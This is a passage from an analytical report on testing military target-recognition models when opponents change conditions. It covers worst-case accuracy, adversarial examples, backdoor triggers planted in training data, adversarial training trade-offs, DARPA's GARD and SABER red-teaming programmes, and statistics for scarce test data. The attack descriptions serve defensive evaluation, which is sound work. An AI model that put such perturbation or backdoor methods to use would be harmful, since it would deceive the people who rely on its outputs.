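| Polarisation | 0.85 |
| Scene | 0.10 |
| Azimuth | −0.24 |

Scores on the ordinary test were nearly useless for choosing a model for the two most damaging shifts. HDANet ranked fifth on the ordinary test but first in new scenes, and ViT, an image model, ranked last on the ordinary test but first from new azimuths. The comparison covers only ten models, which is too few to establish a linear trend, and two of them use extra information about the phase of the radar echo.

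## When an opponent chooses the shift

In the experiments described so far, researchers or circumstances chose the new conditions. In a war, the opponent chooses many of them, such as where to park the vehicles a detector is meant to find, when to move them and what to cover them with.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Most civilian scores are averages. If a_d is a model's accuracy in condition d, and q(d) is the share of cases that occur in that condition, then

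average accuracy = Σ q(d) a_d

In civilian life, circumstances set these weights. Patients don't choose a hospital in order to defeat its software, and a robotaxi's mileage depends on where its customers live. An opponent can pick the weights from Q, the set of mixes that they are able to bring about, and will prefer the mix that is worst for the detector:

worst-case accuracy = min over q in Q of Σ q(d) a_d

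Suppose a detector is right 90 per cent of the time in the open and 30 per cent of the time under trees, and 90 per cent of cases are in the open. Its average accuracy is 84 per cent. If the opponent moves vehicles until 80 per cent of cases are under trees, accuracy falls to 42 per cent with no change to the model. If w is the share of cases under trees, accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60w, so an army that needs 75 per cent accuracy can tolerate at most a quarter of cases being under trees. With only these two conditions, the worst the opponent can do is move every vehicle under trees, which lowers accuracy to 30 per cent.

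The choice of weights also affects which improvement is worth buying:

| Detector | 10% of cases under trees | 80% of cases under trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy in the open raised from 90% to 95% | 88.5% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy under trees raised from 30% to 50% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

A contractor whose payment depends on the average would focus on improving performance on open ground, even though this adds only one point once the opponent has moved. Standard training has the same bias toward the average. Group DRO suits this problem better, as its gain on rare groups in WILDS suggests.

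### Moving, disguising and computing

An opponent who drives under trees or waits for snow changes only how often each condition occurs. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, because crews will use the woods if vehicles survive there but not in fields. Separate scores for each condition are enough to calculate how far the system's overall performance could fall.

Camouflage, decoys and altered vehicles change the images themselves, so they can create a domain in which the software was never tested. Camouflage makes the software miss targets, and decoys cause false alarms that a test set containing only real vehicles can't reveal. To measure either effect, someone has to build examples and record them with the right sensor. Maven's poor performance on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets suggests that a change in appearance can cause errors even when nobody intended to fool the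 software.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, the chapter on attacks in the National Academies' 2023 Air Force study, points out that disguise requires no breach of computer security. Disguise can also corrupt later versions of a model. If analysts mislabel disguised vehicles and the developer retrains on those images, the next version will learn their mistakes.

An opponent with enough knowledge of a model can also compute a small change to an image that makes the model fail. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. In general form, the attacker looks for

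max over δ of loss(h(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where h is the model, x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. Such a change can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. With 10,000 dimensions, a random change typically moves the score of a linear classifier, like those in Miller and colleagues' toy model, only about a hundredth as far as a change of the same length aimed along the classifier's own direction θ. A model that passes a test with heavy random noise may therefore still fail on a slight change that someone has aimed at it.

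DARPA (2019) describes an altered stop sign that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would easily have recognized the stop sign, so a human check would catch such an error if someone saw the image. But if analysts look only at what a detector flags, nobody sees the images in which it missed a vehicle. The National Academies committee found that the effect of attacks on people and software working together was not well understood.

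Opponents may also tamper with the training data. In a backdoor attack, altered training images teach a model to respond to a trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Held-out test images are unlikely to contain the trigger, and the committee considers testing every possible trigger intractable. It recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the system while it is in use.

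### Does one kind of robustness bring another?

The most popular defence against computed changes is adversarial training, in which the developer computes attacks during training and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that a model trained this way can cope worse with new terrain, because adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts.

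They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and shortcut features, which only correlate with the core ones. Under attack, its expected loss is

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error, θ is its list of weights, c₁ is about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The loss is σ² when there is no attack (ε = 0), and an attack increases it by an amount that grows with the size of the weights, ‖θ‖.

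How to measure that size depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change (an ℓ₂ limit), ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of θ. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut carry the same signal. A weight of 1 on the core feature has length 1, while a weight of ½ on each has length 0.71, so the attacker can change the model's output less when the model uses both. If the limit applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ limit), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight gives no protection. Using the shortcut then reduces ‖θ‖ only if the shortcut varies on a larger scale than the core feature and so needs a smaller weight to carry the same signal.

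Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten for each kind of limit. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. With random backgrounds, a network with standard training lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of the same network lost 18.9 per cent. Nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than networks with standard training. On Waterbirds, the same was true of all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

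The type of natural shift mattered too. Blur and noise, which leave the link between object and background intact, lowered each network's accuracy roughly in proportion to its ordinary score. But adversarially trained networks did worse than their ordinary scores would suggest when tested on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. A buyer who checked such a network only with blurred images could miss this weakness.

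A shortcut can improve a model's score under attack. The team tinted small photographs so that colour helped to predict the class, and kept the tint in the test images. Networks trained with a stronger link between colour and class resisted attacks better. A vehicle classifier might similarly pass an attack test because it uses familiar terrain as a cue. The public radar classifiers already use backgrounds this way, but these experiments covered only photographs, so it is not known whether adversarial training would make radar models worse.

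More recent results are mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) confirms that the trade-off exists in many cases, but finds that ℓ∞ changes can reduce reliance on a shortcut when the training data are only moderately biased. The benefit remains in heavily biased data if the core feature is easy enough to learn. The evidence comes from theory and synthetic data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit on real data, where models trained on recordings of individual birds had to classify passive recordings of whole soundscapes.

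Ordinary accuracy may also be a poor guide to accuracy under attack, even where it predicts accuracy in a new domain. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked 231 models during fine-tuning. On one collection of photographs, ordinary accuracy reached about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a very slight attack peaked at about 25 per cent near step 400, then fell to about 10 per cent. In a separate experiment with six visual styles, accuracy on unfamiliar styles closely followed ordinary accuracy. A developer who trains until ordinary accuracy stops rising could therefore make a model easier to attack without seeing any sign of it in ordinary tests or tests in a new domain.

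These studies support testing each kind of shift separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. They don't support a general rule that adversarial training helps or harms performance under natural shift.

### Malware and the order of time

Malware detection is a closer civilian comparison than medicine or driving, because attackers rewrite malware to escape detection. Research on Android malware had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which made the problem look almost solved. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that two common mistakes in experimental design inflated such scores.

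One mistake is to split several years of apps at random, which puts some later apps in the training set and some earlier ones in the test set. The classifier can then learn from malware that did not yet exist when the test apps appeared, which no real product could do. A time-ordered test, like those in Wild-Time, avoids this by testing only on later apps.

The other mistake is to test on a mix of malicious and harmless apps that doesn't match real use. A hypothetical classifier that catches 95 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.96 if half the test apps are malicious, but 0.89 if a tenth are. As in the pneumonia example, only the rarity of the target has changed.

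Pendlebury and colleagues turned their rules for time and proportions into an open-source test framework and used it to evaluate three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years. The framework can also compare ways of slowing the decline, such as active learning, in which the system selects new examples for people to label. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Developers who retrain regularly therefore still need to test each new version on later data.

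The same mistake is easy to make with military imagery. Suppose crews start covering their vehicles with nets in June. A random split of the year's images would put nets in both the training and test sets, so the score would be for a model already trained on nets. Training on images through May and testing on those from June would measure how well the model performs when nets first appear.

Even a time-ordered test can overestimate how well a new system will perform. The opponents in the old data were adapting to the detectors of their time and could not react to a model that nobody had yet deployed, so their reaction will appear only in later data. A falling score doesn't measure evasion alone, however, because some of the change in malware data presumably reflects ordinary changes in software. An army would also find it harder to keep up with its opponents than a security company would.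 The company can collect new malware and examine it at leisure, but a vehicle that a detector missed may leave no record.

### Limits on what an opponent can do

These worst cases assume a more capable opponent than most armies will face. An opponent can wait for snow but cannot produce it. A launcher under trees may have to move into the open before it can fire. Camouflage nets take time to fit, and a net that hides a vehicle from a camera may not hide its warm engine from an infrared sensor. If such constraints limit cases under trees to at most 30 per cent of the total in the earlier example, accuracy is at least 72 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the unrestricted worst case.

 

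Limited access to the model also makes attacks harder. The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks requiring unimpeded access, and that the usual protections on deployed systems make those attacks unlikely to be practical. But the committee warned that an attack developed on an accessible model sometimes works on another. This seems more likely when both models derive from the same public pretrained model.

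Much of the accuracy loss on military imagery also came from conditions no opponent created, such as the Philippine jungle and the Ukrainian snow for Maven. The committee lists dirty sensors and sensor software updates as other ordinary causes of shift. An army that hasn't yet measured its detector's accuracy in each season and type of terrain should probably do that before it pays for adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

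How quickly opponents adapt also varies between systems. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compares three cases. Major combat vehicles and the sensors used to find them change fairly slowly, so the board considers current testing "generally adequate" for target recognition. Systems that suppress roadside bombs may need new versions within days or hours, which requires largely automated testing. In electronic warfare, both sides may adapt in real time, too fast for a person to approve each change, so testers have to check the limits on the system's behaviour beforehand.

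The board's view of target recognition seems too relaxed. An army may keep the same tank for decades, but its crew can change how it looks in an afternoon by covering it with branches. The board assumes that training data are available across different environments, with and without objects that could confuse the system. Its judgement is reasonable when such data exist, but the public radar results show how badly a classifier can do without them.

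### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate attacks. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), was created because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that researchers had defined in advance. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme sought defences against broad categories of attack and planned to evaluate them in realistic scenarios. Its public products include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; a toolbox for attacking and defending models; and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that mislead object detectors.

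DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. These tools should make claims about defences easier to check, but they aren't a general solution. In 2023, four years after DARPA announced GARD, the National Academies committee still found that defences designed for known attacks were not effective against new ones. Certified defences can mathematically guarantee, for example, that no change within a patch of a given size will alter the model's answer. The guarantee doesn't cover larger patches or a vehicle of a new shape.

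The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model. The lack of public field evidence is only weak reassurance, since an army that had fooled an enemy's detector would have good reason to keep it secret.

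SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian describes four stages in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of planning, the team spends nine months on exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, repeats the process with drones, and then writes up the lessons. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of the partners. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the 24-month programme can't finish before mid-2027.

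Bastian argues that earlier work concentrated too much on the model, when an attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer environment a model runs in counts as a valid attack. Allowing such attacks makes the exercises more realistic, but a single success rate would mix failures of perception with failures of computer security. Testers would need separate results for each, because better training images can't fix an insecure data link.

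### Civilian scores against an adaptive opponent

An average score over the conditions in a test set is misleading when the opponent controls how often each condition occurs. Worst-group scores, which WILDS uses for several datasets, are more reliable. The score on any mixture of the tested conditions is at least the score in the worst one, provided that each condition still looks as it did in the test.

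Testers need enough images in each condition to estimate that floor. Suppose a detector is right 80 per cent of the time in each of ten conditions, and the tester has 50 independent images of each. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 71 per cent by chance alone. The tester should therefore retest the lowest-scoring condition on new images before ordering a fix.

Time-ordered tests also remain useful, especially if the tester repeats them whenever new imagery arrives and records how quickly accuracy declines. A fixed test set becomes less useful as the opponent's behavior departs from the conditions it covers. It can still show whether an update has made the model worse at something it used to do well, but a high score gives little assurance that the model will perform well next month. If the set leaks, it can also help an opponent find the model's weaknesses.

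A fixed set also usually covers only a few strengths of each shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger. Natural fog may not reach that strength, but an opponent can keep adding camouflage until the detector fails.

A red team can search for that point before the opponent does. It should work with only the time, materials and knowledge that a real opponent would have, because a team with unlimited access to the model may find weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the field. Testers can then add each weak condition the team finds to the list of conditions they score separately.

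## Testing with few sites, few targets and little feedback

Once a red team has found a condition in which a model does badly, the tester needs enough images of that condition to measure the model's accuracy, and in military work she often can't get them. She may have four test ranges and a few dozen recordings of the target that matters most. A civilian researcher with 323 wildlife cameras can estimate how much accuracy varies from one camera to the next. A tester with four ranges can estimate the variation between ranges only very roughly, even if each range supplies a million images.

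### Forecasting accuracy at a new site

Suppose a vehicle detector scores 90, 84, 78 and 88 per cent at four sites. The mean is 85 per cent and the standard deviation is 5.3 points. The 95 per cent prediction interval for a fifth site is

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of sites, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new site's difference from the average, and the 1/k allows for error in the average. With four sites, t is 3.18, because four scores give a poor estimate of the spread. The margin is 18.8 points, so the interval runs from about 66 per cent to the maximum of 100.

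The table keeps the mean and standard deviation the same and changes only the number of sites.

| Sites tested | Margin either side of 85% | Interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 points | 3% to the ceiling |
| 3 | 26 points | 59% to the ceiling |
| 4 | 19 points | 66% to the ceiling |
| 10 | 13 points | 72% to 98% |
| 30 | 11 points | 74% to 96% |
| Unlimited | 10 points | 75% to 95% |

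More images from the same four sites hardly narrow the margin. With 1,000 independent images at each site, sampling error is about 1.1 points per site. Increasing that to 100,000 almost eliminates the error but shrinks the margin by less than half a point. Beyond 30 sites, adding more sites doesn't help much either, because the remaining 10 points come from real differences in the model's performance between places, which only a more consistent model can reduce.

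A vendor might quote a much narrower interval for the same scores. With 30 sites, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average over all sites is 83 to 87 per cent. That interval is useful to a buyer who will use the detector at hundreds of sites, but a commander who is going to one site needs the wider interval.

Scores from two sites are close to useless for predicting accuracy at a third. The tumour model scored 78.7 per cent at one unseen hospital and 67.3 per cent at another, which gives a margin of 125 points. Without further assumptions, those scores put no limit on its accuracy at a third hospital.

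When labels are scarce, spreading them over more sites is usually better. Suppose true accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tester can label 1,200 images. With 300 images at each of four sites, the margin would typically be about 19 points. With 100 images at each of 12 sites, it would be about 14. Using 24 sites would not reduce it further, because 50 images per site leave too much sampling error in each site's score.

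### When the new site differs from all the old ones

The formula assumes that sampling error within each site is small. Otherwise, s exaggerates the differences between sites. It also assumes that site scores are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful near 100 per cent. On the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used, the interval calculated from the four sites is about 60 to 97 per cent, and its lower end is lower than in the simple version.

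The most important condition is that the old sites and the new one come from the same population. If they don't, the new site's score can fall well outside the formula's interval, as Africa's does in FMoW, the satellite dataset. On the later images, the model scored 59.1 per cent in Oceania, 55.7 in the Americas, 55.4 in Asia and 55.6 in Europe. From these four scores, the formula gives an interval of about 50 to 63 per cent for a fifth region, but the model scored 32.3 per cent in Africa.

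This example is hand-picked, since Africa was the region that stood out, but a new theatre could easily stand out in the same way. Armies presumably choose test ranges because they are available, open and safe, and testing at four ranges in one desert is closer to testing at one site than at four. The tester can't tell this from the four scores, so she has to compare the places themselves.

Brown and colleagues suggest consulting experts and intelligence reports about which conditions are likely, and updating the test set when the expected threat changes. They also recommend that evaluators tell operators the conditions in which they tested a model. An operator in a snowy forest could then see that all four ranges were dry and open, which would be more useful to her than the 85 per cent figure.

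A tester can also choose her few sites so that they cover more combinations of conditions. Four conditions with three levels each, such as terrain, season, viewing angle and time of day, make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of levels. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by a group of universities for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes CODEX, a tool that applies this idea to image collections. It lists the combinations missing from a dataset and helps decide which images to label first. In the center's trials, accuracy varied more on test images with combinations absent from the training data. Nine tests are still less informative than 81, and the method covers only conditions that someone has thought to record.

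### Few targets and clean records

Rare targets create a similar problem within a single site. Suppose a detector finds a missile launcher in all 30 trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses no launchers in 30 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.5 per cent. A detector with that miss rate would get through 30 trials without a miss one time in 20. For n trials without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 per cent, the tester needs 299 trials without a miss. If the detector misses one launcher in 30 trials, the bound rises to about 15 per cent.

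The trials also have to be independent. If the 30 trials are five flights over each of six launchers, and the result depends mostly on how each launcher is painted and parked, the evidence is closer to that from six trials, for which the bound is 39 per cent.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because the tester needs only images without targets, which are plentiful. She can save her recordings of real launchers for estimating misses. A contractor's report that gives a very precise false-alarm rate may still contain almost no information about misses.

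For failures that kill people, a convincing clean record has to be far longer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that it would take 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human rate, at 95 per cent confidence. For a rate of r deaths per mile, the calculation is

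miles needed = −ln(0.05)/r = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need more than 12 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate itself to within 20 per cent would require a record with about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the distance needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

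Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost as far as the lowest of these figures. But it drove them in a commercial service, so much of the evidence came after release. The result also holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, points out in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strictly, each software update or new city restarts the count, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

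Strigini accepts the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. Testers can add evidence by measuring a more common outcome. Americans were about 70 times as likely to suffer a reported injury in a crash as to die in one, so a similar test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles. A military tester could likewise count how often a detector briefly loses a vehicle it has been following. This helps only if the common error has the same causes as the serious one, which the tester would have to check.

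### Choosing a model on two images

Small groups also mislead developers choosing between versions of a model, as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shows. For four of its five datasets, the researchers trained a small network on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. They divided the images into four groups by the correct label and a shortcut, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images.

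In one version of the tumour data, the network classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly. Two of the four groups were rare, with only two images each. Both errors were in one of these rare groups, so the network scored zero there and 100 per cent in the other three groups, an average of 75 per cent. On a test set with 1,700 images from each group, that average was only 55.3 per cent.

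A group with only two images can only score 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A model that is right on 30 per cent of a rare group has a 9 per cent chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 85 per cent. In practice the chance is lower, because versions of a model make many of the same errors, but a perfect score is still weaker evidence of accuracy the more versions a developer tries.

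The researchers saw this with a method that removes the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. The developer has to choose which layer to remove it from. On one set of face photographs, the first layer scored best on the validation images, but the sixth scored best on the test images. Wrong group labels made the choice still less reliable. In another experiment, where software had assigned the groups, the chosen version averaged 57.0 per cent on the test set. Another of the 20 versions with the best validation scores would have come close to the 68.7 per cent that the method achieved with correct groups.

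A tester can't rely on software to find the rare groups either. The study used a method that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the network. Only 20 per cent of the images the method placed in one rare group belonged there. On some tumour data, it picked out slides with a black bar across them and missed the difference between hospitals.

A developer with so few examples should probably choose the training settings using conditions with plenty of data, then use the rare images once, as a final check. Reporting "2 of 2" instead of "100 per cent" would also show how little evidence there is.

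### Simulated and synthetic images

Simulation can supply any number of images, but a score on simulated images is informative only if the simulator reproduces the features the model uses. Simulators can fall far short of this. In the SAMPLE experiments, networks trained on simulated radar images did little better than guessing on real ones.

A more modest approach is to simulate changes to real images. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center built a virtual camera system with separate models of the lens, the camera and the detector. The center simulated damaged pixels, lower brightness, and half and double the resolution, and found that the detector's performance changed with the hardware. A tester could use such a system to decide which faults to investigate first, but not yet to predict a fielded sensor's accuracy, because the center still needed to calibrate the settings, ideally against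 a real detection system.

Synthetic images from a generative model can help with training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that the best method overall, which came first in six of nine comparisons, uses such a model to alter a real image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the classifier was probably using a shortcut, and the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. On faces with a watermark that predicted the label, the method raised average group accuracy from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent. On one version of the tumour data, however, it did not raise the average, and it lowered the worst group's score from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

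These results depend on a good teacher, and the researchers used a second network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert. A force with two images of a rare launcher couldn't train such a network, and it would have few people who could do the job by eye with radar images. The generator also learned only from the original training images, so it has no information about a vehicle that isn't in them.

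Testing on synthetic images is riskier than training on them, because a force can still use real images to test a detector trained on synthetic ones. If the test images are synthetic and the generator draws every launcher in the same unrealistic way, a detector can score well by recognising the generator's mistakes, and the force has no results on real images to check that score against.

### Combining cheap tests with expensive ones

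A programme usually produces a lot of partial evidence before its final test, including simulations, contractor tests and trials with cheaper sensors. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that testers should combine this evidence. They ask programmes to record the fidelity of each test (how accurately it represents the real system and its surroundings), work out how the tests relate to one another, and then combine the results mathematically.

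The paper's example is a drone system that finds people and vehicles. The example uses original and blurred video, footage from a cheap drone and a better one, and footage from video games. The paper also shows how a contractor could share useful evidence without handing over its data. For instance, a map of where in the picture the detector made mistakes showed that most were near the edges, so a government tester with the map would know to place some targets there. The paper doesn't measure how much testing this approach would save.

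The Acquisition Innovation Research Center did measure a saving, though only in simulation. Its method chooses each test by weighing the cost against the expected reduction in uncertainty about whether a system meets its requirements. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for one yes-or-no requirement is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the system meets the requirement. H is 1 when p is one half, and falls to 0.1 when the tester is about 98.7 per cent sure. The team applied the method to a car's vision system in driving simulations with different levels of realism.

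| Test plan | Tests needed for H below 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fidelity, chosen by the method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Highest fidelity only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random selection | 12 | 3.07 |

The mixed plan needed more tests but used 63 per cent less computing effort than a plan with only the most realistic tests. Even the most realistic tests were simulations, so the result doesn't show how many flights over real vehicles a force could avoid.

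The method also needs an estimate of how likely each kind of test is to give the same result as real use, and a mistake in that estimate can be serious. Suppose a simulated test agrees with reality 70 per cent of the time, whether the system is good or bad. One pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten independent passes would multiply them by nearly 4,800. But if the simulator draws the ground wrongly in every run, that error may explain all ten passes, and together they could be worth little more than one. Repeating cheap tests can reduce random error, but it can't correct an error that the tests share.

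### Using results from earlier systems

Bayesian methods let a tester start from what earlier tests suggest and then update it with new results. The starting distribution is called the prior and the updated one the posterior. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends giving the earlier evidence less weight if the system or its environment has changed. A common way to do this is

posterior(p) ∝ L_new(p) × L_old(p)^a × prior(p)

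where L is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed results if the miss rate is p, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector had no misses in 100 trials in a familiar desert and none in 30 trials in a new forest. Starting from a prior that treats all miss rates as equally likely, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate in the forest is 2.3 per cent if the desert trials count fully, 5.7 per cent if they count for a fifth, and 9.2 per cent if they don't count at all.

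The result here depends largely on the weight, and the tester can't tell from 30 trials without a miss which weight is right. Too high a weight can also hide a failure. If the detector missed six of the 30 launchers in the forest, giving the desert trials full weight would produce an estimated miss rate of about 5 per cent, although the rate in the forest trials was 20 per cent. The tester should therefore publish the result for several weights, including zero.

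The center compared several Bayesian ways of combining developmental and operational tests, using reliability data from the Army's Stryker vehicles. It found a benefit, but stressed that testers must be able to justify their assumptions. Mechanical reliability is probably an easier case than perception, since a change of surroundings is unlikely to affect an axle as badly as it affected the radar classifiers.

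It may be safer to use the spread between sites from earlier systems than to use their accuracy. Suppose an older detector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over 30 sites. If the tester assumes that the new detector varies as much, her four sites give a margin of about 12 points instead of 19. The average still comes from the new detector's own scores. The assumption could be wrong if the new model uses different features, but a force with records of several older detectors could check how much the spread changed from one to the next.

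### Models that need few labels

A pretrained model may need fewer local examples if its earlier training taught it features useful for the new task. The evidence is mixed. CLIP was close to useless on the wildlife images without fine-tuning, but ten labelled local scenes recovered most of the accuracy the Waymo-trained car detector lost in Germany.

The number of examples in each group seems to matter a lot. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also tried retraining only the last layer of its networks on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, retraining with 93 images per group raised average group accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent. With eight per group, the change ranged from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about eight. The networks had no pretraining,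 and the small sets came from images they had already trained on, so a pretrained network and fresh images might give better results.

A model that needs fewer labels for training still needs just as many for testing. Even if it learned from ten examples, it must complete 299 independent trials without a miss to demonstrate a miss rate of no more than 1 per cent. If a force has 40 recordings of a launcher and a pretrained model needs only ten of them, the main advantage is that 30 remain for testing.

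### Learning about errors after fielding

If testing before use can't settle the question, evidence from use becomes more important. Brown and colleagues expect operators to monitor a deployed model and request changes when it does badly. Seif and colleagues say one of the Pentagon test office's goals is to continuously track any loss of performance in theatre. Both kinds of monitoring depend on someone eventually finding out what was in the images.

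Clinics often find out from a later diagnosis whether a model was right, though drift can take a long time to detect when the disease is rare. Driving fleets record crashes and can replay what their sensors detected beforehand. A military user may never learn that a launcher was hidden under trees, or that a vehicle she reported as a launcher was a fuel truck.

The feedback that does arrive is also one-sided, because analysts mostly check what the detector flags. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers, and the detector finds 60 of them and raises 20 false alarms. If analysts check every alarm, 75 per cent turn out to be correct. The crews then improve their camouflage, and the detector finds only 30 launchers, with ten false alarms. The share of correct alarms is still 75 per cent, although the detector now misses 70 launchers instead of 40. The number of alarms has halved, but that would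 also happen if half the launchers had left.

Retraining on confirmed detections can make this worse. The new training set contains the launchers the old model could already find, and any hidden ones it missed are either labeled as empty ground or left out.

Checking a random sample of unflagged images is sound, but it takes a lot of work when targets are rare. If 40 of 100,000 unflagged images contain a launcher, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Analysts would do better to concentrate on images the detector nearly flagged, and on places where another sensor or a human source reported something.

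Testers can also use a second, independent search to estimate how many targets the detector misses. Suppose the detector finds 60 launchers in an area, analysts who haven't seen its results find 50, and 40 are on both lists. The detector found 40 of the analysts' 50, so its estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, and the estimated total is 60/0.8, or 75 launchers. But if the same camouflage hides launchers from both, the true detection rate will be lower than this estimate. A search with a different kind of sensor is therefore a better check than a second look at the same pictures.

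Sometimes an army learns months later what was in an image, when it captures the ground or the other side's records. It can use that information to score the detector only if it kept the original images and the detector's outputs, including the images in which the detector found nothing.

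## Classified test data and the rules for defence testing

Armies usually classify the images and detector outputs they keep for later scoring. Images can reveal what a sensor can detect and which places an army is watching. Labels reveal what its analysts know, and scores can reveal to an enemy where the detector fails. Secrecy is therefore often justified, but it removes some of the checks that exposed mistakes in civilian work. US defence rules nominally replace several of those checks, but the office that oversees operational testing has lost much of its staff.

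### What secrecy does to evidence about shift

Only people with the right clearance and a need for the data may work with classified images. A programme can't post a puzzling image online or send it to a university specialist, so a few analysts may do all the labelling and repeat each other's mistakes. Even government testers can struggle to get access. Critics on the armed services committees quoted GAO's finding that a 2025 reorganisation limited the operational test office's use of secure rooms and made classified programmes harder to oversee, in a letter to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

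Secrecy also keeps programmes apart from each other. Suppose three programmes each test a detector at four sites, and each finds a standard deviation of 5.3 points between sites. On its own, each programme has a margin of about 19 points when it forecasts accuracy at a new site. If the three detectors can be assumed to vary equally, the programmes can combine their estimates of the spread. That gives nine degrees of freedom instead of three, and the margin falls to

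2.26 × 5.3 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 13 points

They would only have to exchange a short table of site scores, not images. But the scores must be calculated the same way. The car detectors that moved between Germany and the US did well or badly on the same images depending on how closely a box had to fit the car.

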